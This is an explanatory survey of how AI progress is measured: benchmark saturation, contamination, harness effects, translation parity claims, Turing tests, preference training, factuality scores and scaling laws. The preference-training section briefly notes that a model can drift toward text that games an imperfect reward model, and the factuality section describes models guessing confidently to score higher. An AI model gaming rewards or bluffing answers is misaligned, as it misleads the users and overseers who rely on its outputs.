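The dates on which models passed human scores are less certain than they look, because they depend on how the model was tested and whose score is the baseline. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the estimated expert score on MMLU in December 2023, with 90.0 percent, by drawing on 32 sampled answers to each question. With the usual five examples in the prompt, it scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4. The MATH baseline comes from one person, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A doctoral student in computer science who did not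 especially like mathematics scored 40 percent, and Google's Minerva passed that score only 15 months after the test's release.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. This baseline shows that some people can solve each task without training, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 percent.

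MMLU and MATH lasted longest, even though progress on both was faster than published forecasts had predicted. FrontierMath Tier 4 has much harder problems than MATH, but it started from about the same score and lasted a third as long. This is consistent with faster progress in mathematics, but one pair of tests is weak evidence for a trend, and as early as 2019 GLUE had lasted only 14 months.

### Saturation in larger samples

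Famous tests are a biased sample of benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. Only half of the 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so many had results from too few dates to extrapolate.

Ott and colleagues used a program to group 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, drawn from 654 benchmarks with longer histories. Of these curves, 460 (43 percent) rose steadily, 378 (35 percent) rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22 percent) stayed nearly flat for a time before rising sharply. A flat stretch was therefore weak evidence that progress on a task had ended. Some of the curves that rose early flattened because scores had reached the test's ceiling, and others because researchers had run out of ideas or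 lost interest.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them in current use by large developers. They asked whether the leading models still differ by more than measurement error. Their index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n]  
R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  
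index = e^(−R²)

SE estimates the error in the gap between the two scores. If a test has 10,000 questions and the scores are 92 and 90 percent, SE is about 4 percentage points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 43 percent of those less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

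The total of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to divide by √n. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but they used √n to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. With n, the error in the example falls to 0.4 points and the index to practically zero, so the same test counts as fully able to separate the models. When they switched to n across their sample, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more useful for comparing tests than for counting saturated ones.

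The index also lacks a separate check that scores are near the ceiling, so five models tied at 30 percent would count as saturation. Akhtar and colleagues themselves call that situation stagnation and expect that a new method could end it. The distinction matters for extrapolation because scores have much more room to rise from 30 percent than from 98 percent.

Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI among the expert-made tests that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. This is no longer true of the test's first version. By November 2026, ten models in ARC Prize's results table had all scored 98.5 percent on it, which gives the highest possible saturation index, 1.

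### Why hard tests fall quickly

How long a test lasts depends on how hard its designers made it as well as on how fast models improved. Designers choose questions that current models get wrong but that look solvable. If they had chosen harder ones, the lifetimes in the table would be longer even at the same rate of progress.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) selected directly for questions that leading models failed, so a low score at launch was close to guaranteed. Contributors had to try their questions on the models before sending them to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this step, and the reviewers then reduced the number further.

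Such a filter can even create apparent progress. Suppose a model's output varies from run to run, so that it has a 30 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will fail about 700 of them on the first try. If the designers keep only those 700, the model's score on the new test is zero, but a second run of the same model will get about 210 right, or 30 percent. The real effect is much smaller, because a model's answers to most questions vary less than this and the designers used several models.

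Once a test is well known, developers work to raise their scores on it. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer reports from 2022 to 2025, so a good score has publicity value. Developers can collect similar questions, pay experts to write more, or reward a reasoning model for answering them correctly. This produces some real ability, but it may improve tested skills faster than untested ones.

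Selection does not explain why the tests became so much harder. In 2016 a test just out of models' reach required finding the right words in a Wikipedia paragraph, and by 2025 it required research mathematics. Designers would not have needed to raise the difficulty so far if models had made no progress, so the sequence of tests is better evidence of progress than how long any one of them lasted.

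### Shortcuts and leaked questions

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model gets answers right by a method that will fail elsewhere. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a GLUE task in which the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. In the training data, the answer is usually "yes" when the sentences share most of their words, so counting shared words works surprisingly well.

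McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs in which word overlap doesn't show whether one sentence implies the other. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not imply it. A BERT model that scored 84 percent on the ordinary test answered "yes" to nearly everything in HANS. On pairs where the answer was "no", it got fewer than one in five right in each of the three main categories, while guessing would have got half right. Adding such examples to the training data largely fixed the problem, so the network could learn the distinction, but the original data rarely required it.

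Leaked questions, or contamination, are a more direct problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured the effect on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. For the study, people wrote more than 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in features such as the number of steps and the share of people who solved the problems.

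Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with partial memorisation. The leading models showed little or no gap. Contamination therefore distorted comparisons between models more than the best scores, at least in school arithmetic.

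A change to Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests into one ranking, gives weaker evidence for the same problem. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* (2026), an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, the company moved to a version with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Their developers may have trained too closely on the public tests, but the kinds of tasks also changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to contamination.

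### Faulty questions

Errors in a test can push scores in either direction. If the answer key has errors, some correct answers count as mistakes, so even a model that answers every question correctly gets less than full marks. A model that scores higher than that may have learned the errors along with the questions.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, in which automatic checks decide whether a repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI announced the results of an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them (about 82) had checks that rejected correct repairs, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a capable programmer who had never seen the original repairs could lose up to 16 points on correct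 repairs.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite its finding that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test's projects rather than general programming ability. Much of the difference between two high scores may therefore come from familiarity with those projects.

FrontierMath also had errors, even though mathematicians wrote and reviewed it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43, so the rise from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent compares scores on slightly different sets of problems. Removing seven problems could not by itself produce a rise that large, but scores near the top before the correction would have been hard to interpret.

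### The software around the model

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and stores what happens between steps. The effect is usually modest for single questions, but it was very large on ARC-AGI-3, where a game can run for many turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9 percent, for about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

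Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about eight weeks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the older model gained from retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

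Whether ARC-AGI-3 has been passed depends on whether models may use the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with it in November 2026 but 70.3 percent with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Human players remember their previous moves, so there is a fair case for giving models the same help. If only the Standard harness counts, ARC-AGI-3 has not been passed, and the number of passed tests falls from eight to seven.

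The same post suggests that a perfect score is a poor guide to everyday use. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own writing, design and programming, reported that none of its testers switched back to GPT-6.2 Astra. Other users praised it for difficult mathematics. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with a model that is strongest on problems with checkable answers.

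An average score can also hide unreliability. A model that answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time will get ten independent variations all right only 60 percent of the time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) introduces a test of reliability, with 544 elementary prompts that a model should answer correctly every time. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress over the preceding six months. It has also invited the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, so the selection effect will apply to this test too.

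### Gains on questions that models have not seen

Scores on hidden questions have risen quickly, which suggests that leaked questions don't explain most of the progress. ARC Prize reports its best scores only on questions it does not publish. According to its review of 2025, the leading commercial model on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent at $0.50 per task.

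To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its hidden questions to the developer's computers, and the developer could in principle record them. ARC Prize keeps another set fully private for its public competition, where the best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent at $0.20 per task. That entry ran on a much smaller budget than Opus 4.5, so the gap between its score and Opus 4.5's 37.6 percent does not measure leakage.

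Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Only four of the tests were private, which is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Still, the result fits the view that models can improve on a test without seeing its questions.

Developers can train on tasks similar to a test's even when the test's own tasks are secret. Anyone who knows the format of ARC-AGI-2, for example, can generate thousands of similar puzzles for training. A high score on the hidden tasks then shows that the model can solve new puzzles of a familiar type, which takes more than memory but less than the ability to handle any unfamiliar problem. ARC-AGI-3 went further by introducing games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, but developers still had more than five months between its launch and Astra's result to build practice games of their own.

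## Human judgements of translations and generated text

Many texts can't be scored against an answer key. Two good translations of a sentence may share hardly any words, and a news story can read well and still be false. Researchers therefore ask people to rate machine output, usually for fluency (how natural it reads) and accuracy (whether the source or the facts support it). Readers can judge fluency immediately, but checking accuracy takes time and often expert knowledge. Machine translation has the longest record of both kinds of rating.

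### What BLEU counts

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so for years translation researchers relied on BLEU, an automatic score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). It compares a machine translation with a human one, called the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP penalizes translations shorter than the reference.

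Suppose the reference is "the committee will not approve the new budget this year". A machine translation that leaves out only "not" has precisions of 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6 for sequences of one to four words and a length penalty of 0.89, so its BLEU is 0.67. "This year the panel is going to reject the new budget" has the right meaning but scores zero, because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference.

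Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these accidents. BLEU was useful while systems made many crude errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) says that scores based on word overlap agree less well with human judgement as translations improve.

### From phrase tables to a single network

Until the mid-2010s, the leading systems translated phrase by phrase. They compared millions of sentences with their translations and stored matching phrases in a table with probabilities. To translate a new sentence, they searched for the combination of phrases with the highest combined score from the table and an n-gram language model. The output often had the wrong word order or word endings that did not agree.

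Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced the table with two LSTMs. The first reads the source sentence and turns it into a list of numbers. The second is a language model that starts from that list and writes the translation word by word:

p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Five neural networks, each of which compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers before translating it, together reached a BLEU score of 34.8 (out of 100) on English-to-French news, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Other researchers soon added attention, which removed the need to compress the whole sentence into one list.

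*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compared Google's new neural system with its phrase-based one. Bilingual raters saw translations of 500 isolated sentences side by side and scored each from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. Google reported roughly 60 percent fewer translation errors on several language pairs. For Chinese to English, that figure matches how much of the gap in scores between the phrase-based system and human translators the neural system closed, (4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.6, rather than a count of mistakes.

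The same work shows that BLEU can rise without an improvement in human ratings. Google gave its English-to-French system extra training that rewarded higher BLEU, and the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' average moved from 4.46 to 4.44.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of single sentences from a 2017 test set. They also rated the system's translations clearly higher than those by non-professionals.

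In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50 percent of cases and the human in 41 percent, a difference that chance could explain. When they judged the accuracy of whole documents, they preferred the human in 52 percent and the machine in 37 percent. Single sentences can hide errors such as translating a company's name in two different ways. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version in both settings.

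Another problem, reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), was that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

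Members of both groups later wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which recommends professional raters, whole documents and source texts that are not translations. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied similar standards to three language directions from a 2019 competition. Only the claim of parity from English to German held up. Microsoft's result was valid for isolated sentences judged by non-expert raters, but it did not extend to the work of a professional translator.

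### Machine translation at WMT

The 2019 competition was part of WMT, an annual conference where developers submit systems and people evaluate them. In some of its evaluations, professionals mark every error and its severity. *REBEAL* (2026) uses those annotations to rank the human reference translation among the systems. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth across three pairs, one of which had two references.

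However, human translations vary in quality as a baseline. Depending on the language pair, between 18.6 and 86.7 percent of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, so a system that outperforms the references may not outperform a careful translator.

The 2025 evaluation covered 60 systems. It used professional annotators, whole documents and source texts that people had written in the original language, which met most of the objections to the Microsoft study. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The ratings could not reliably separate the members of that group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model, did best overall. The leading systems still had trouble with specialist terms, non-standard text and grammatical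 gender.

Automatic scores were wrong again. They ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it well below the best systems. The newer scores come from neural networks trained to imitate human ratings, and they miss some surprising errors. *In the Blind* (2026) used three of them to choose the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. Without a separate language check, this method chose text in the wrong language for 162 documents. In one case, all three scores favoured a fluent Russian translation when the task was to translate into Kazakh.

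Some evaluators now use general language models as judges instead. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries this way in 21 language pairs, and translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that the judge may give lower scores to translations that depart from the structure of the source, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the 2025 ratings. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds low agreement among both human and machine annotators, and on some tasks a model agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other.

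Ordinary test sets no longer separate the best systems well. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *HardMTBench* that 22 systems scored within eight points of each other on a standard Chinese-English test. To address this problem, Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that current systems fail to translate correctly. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurses" in Czech. An input is eligible only if at least eight of ten machine translations of it fail, so the collection can show which errors remain but not how common they are in everyday use.

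### Telling generated text from human writing

Free text, unlike a translation, has no source to compare it with, so researchers often ask whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had it write articles of about 200 words. About 80 people for each size of model judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They classified 86 percent of articles correctly when the machine text came from a deliberately poor model, 76 percent with the smallest GPT-3 and 52 percent with the largest. Guessing would give 50 percent. A follow-up with articles of about 500 words also gave 52 percent for the largest model.

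Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether untrained raters could tell human-written stories, news articles and recipes from machine-generated ones. The 780 participants each judged five texts, and were right 57.9 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 percent with GPT-3. Of three kinds of brief training, the most effective showed raters annotated examples, and it raised accuracy with GPT-3 only to about 55 percent. Raters often relied on grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 handled well.

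When readers detect generated text only at chance level, the text has no flaw that ordinary readers notice quickly, but it may still be false. GPT-3 generated its articles from only a headline, so the events, names and quotations in them were made up. OpenAI noted that false details could reveal that such an article was generated, but readers have to know or look up the facts to spot them.

### Conversation and the Turing test

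In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person. The judge can probe for weaknesses by asking questions, which a reader of a fixed article cannot do. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition that began in the 1990s, reserved a grand prize for a program that passed robustly. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, the organisers never awarded it and ended the competition in 2020. The paper also cites a large public game from 2023, in which people identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when the partner was a bot.

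Jones and Bergen next ran a controlled test with 500 participants, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). After five-minute conversations, judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 percent. The title is a little too strong, because judges of GPT-4 did no better than guessing but rated real people as human more often than GPT-4.

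*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used Turing's original arrangement, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and then picks which one is the person. The 284 participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games when a prompt told the model to act as a shy young person who uses internet slang, but in only 36 percent without that persona. They chose ELIZA in 23 percent of games and GPT-4o, also without a persona, in 21 percent.

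GPT-4.5 clearly passed this version of the test, which shows that a model can seem human for five minutes to a judge with no special training. Much of the questioning was small talk, and ELIZA's score suggests that some judges took short, unhelpful replies as signs of a person. An expert with an hour and a list of difficult questions would be much harder to fool, and could also identify a model because it knows too much.

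### Training on human preferences

The persona result shows how much people's judgements can change when the model stays the same. Training can produce a more lasting change. GPT-3 was fluent but often failed to do what users asked, because it had learned in pretraining to continue text, and a plausible continuation of one question may be another question. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

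1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their responses, using the same next-token training as before.
2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 other prompts, the model produced several responses, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second network to give each response a number, so that the responses people preferred got higher numbers.
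3. **Optimisation.** The model wrote responses to new prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Each pair of ranked responses contributes this loss to the reward model's training:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The prompt is x, y₁ is the response that the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other response, and r is the reward. The function σ converts the difference in rewards into the probability that a person prefers y₁. If the reward model gives y₁ a reward of 2 and y₂ a reward of 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

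In the third step, the training software tries to raise

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to response y, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it after the first step. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the demonstrations, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model can drift towards strange text that happens to get a high reward, because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining to limit losses of ability on other tasks.

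Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85 percent of comparisons. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, so careful prompting could already produce part of the improvement. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

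A forecast based only on model size or pretraining compute would have missed InstructGPT's improvement. Part of the change was in what the model was trained to produce. It got better at giving responses that contractors had been asked to reward, but their preferences don't measure truth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive responses, so training on such ratings can favour confidence over accuracy.

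InstructGPT was nevertheless more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks where the response should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

### Measuring factual errors

An early test of truthfulness, *TruthfulQA* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, including one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best GPT-3 set-up answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse, because they had learned popular falsehoods better. Preference training soon weakened that pattern, and the questions have been public so long that the test is now mainly of historical interest.

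*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer. The question writers tried to write questions that GPT-4 would get wrong, so error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The table adds results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025. All the models answered without web search.

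| Model | Year of result | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 29 | 36 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 2025 | 55 | 40 | 5 |

A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5 thinking mini, the other small OpenAI model, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

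In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such rankings are part of why models state falsehoods. Their explanation begins with pretraining, during which a network can learn spelling from patterns across many examples but cannot learn a stranger's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once in a sample is an estimate of how much the sample has missed altogether.

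That does not explain why a finished assistant guesses instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of most benchmarks, which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns nothing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

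The two small models in the table fit this account, since one declined to answer far more often than the other but gave nearly as many correct answers. This comparison does not prove the account, because the models also differ in other ways.

### Fluency and accuracy compared

Fluency improved before factual accuracy. By 2020, readers could no longer reliably tell short GPT-3 articles from human ones, while in 2025 a leading model still gave wrong answers to 40 percent of SimpleQA's questions. These results aren't directly comparable, because SimpleQA selects for difficult questions and a detection test can't measure improvement once readers do no better than chance. But the training method would lead us to expect this order. Every sentence of the training text contains evidence about grammar, while a particular birthday may occur once in billions of words. Even a model that gave every date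 equal probability would lose only about log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits on that birthday, too little to noticeably change its average loss over a long text.

Recent results suggest that accuracy is now improving faster than fluency, which has little room left to improve. Part of the gain comes from models that decline to answer more often. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and about 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, although the share of correct answers had changed little.

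Language models are more accurate when they look facts up than when they rely on memory alone. OpenAI tested its models with web search on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and reported in 2025 that 4.8 percent of responses from GPT-5 thinking contained a major factual error, compared with 22 percent for its predecessor, o3. Another language model graded the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large. At the 4.8 percent rate, if errors are independent, a person who reads 20 responses has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one major error, and probably could not detect it from the writing alone.

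## Experiments on how error falls as models grow

Published models differ in size, data, design and post-training, so comparing GPT-5 with o3 cannot show which difference reduced the errors. In a controlled scaling experiment, researchers separate these causes by training many models that differ only in the number of parameters, the amount of text or the training compute. They measure each model's loss and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. If the formula also holds for much larger models, a developer can estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it.

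### Power laws in recurrent networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran such experiments at the Chinese company Baidu for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For language modelling, they trained on portions of the One Billion Word Benchmark ranging from 0.1 to 40 percent, each about twice as large as the last. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest loss on a fixed validation text. These experiments and similar ones on translation, images and speech took about 50 years of GPU time in total.

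The loss of the word-predicting models followed a power law in the number of training words, m:

loss = a × m^(−0.0656)

Doubling the text reduced the loss by 4.4 percent. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text, if the formula held that far. Theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that doubling the data cut the error by 29 or 50 percent. Nobody could explain why the measured exponent was so much closer to zero.

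Hestness and colleagues also compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks and found almost exactly the same exponent for both. A better design or training method lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that holds generally, a new design gives the same percentage improvement at every scale and does not change how much more data the next improvement needs.

They expected every curve to have three parts. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Error then follows the power law over a long stretch, and finally the curve flattens as it nears the irreducible loss. None of their tests on real tasks reached the flat part.

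### The Kaplan formulas

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI study known as Kaplan, extended this work to Transformers. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only the size of the model limited the result, the loss was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

and when only the amount of data limited it,

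L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

When the researchers divided compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11 percent. The shape of the network mattered little. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

These formulas include no term for irreducible loss, so they imply that loss can fall to zero, which the researchers knew could not be right. They also showed that their formulas for compute and for data contradict each other at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the trend must break by that point. They had no solid theoretical explanation for any of the formulas.

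The Kaplan study found that as training compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Large models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

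### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind and reached a different recommendation. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

In its second method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that every run used the same amount of compute. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too little text. The paper found this best size for nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and fitted a power law to the results. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount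 of data as C^0.51, where C is the compute budget.

The first method took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute during training, and gave exponents of 0.50 for model size and 0.50 for data. The third fitted a single formula to all the final losses and gave 0.46 and 0.54. All three methods imply that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute should be used to train a model with roughly ten times the parameters on roughly ten times the tokens.

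Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The one with 2.80 billion parameters, near the size they recommended, finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, near the size Kaplan recommended. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as had been used to train Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, although it had a quarter as many parameters.

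Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The best ratio also depends on the text, and at least one group has found that it is lower for better data.

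### Why the Kaplan advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decay for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so a model measured after a few billion tokens had not yet benefited from it. This made short runs look worse than they should have.

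Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explains little. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected features of the experiment one after another, measuring the exponent for model size after each correction. This took more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
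|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up matched to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Training settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's unadjusted exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes a later correction for the amount of text processed per step.

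The last layer of a language model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. This takes a small part of a large model's compute but most of a tiny model's, so leaving it out of the count understated the compute of the smallest models by up to 90 percent.

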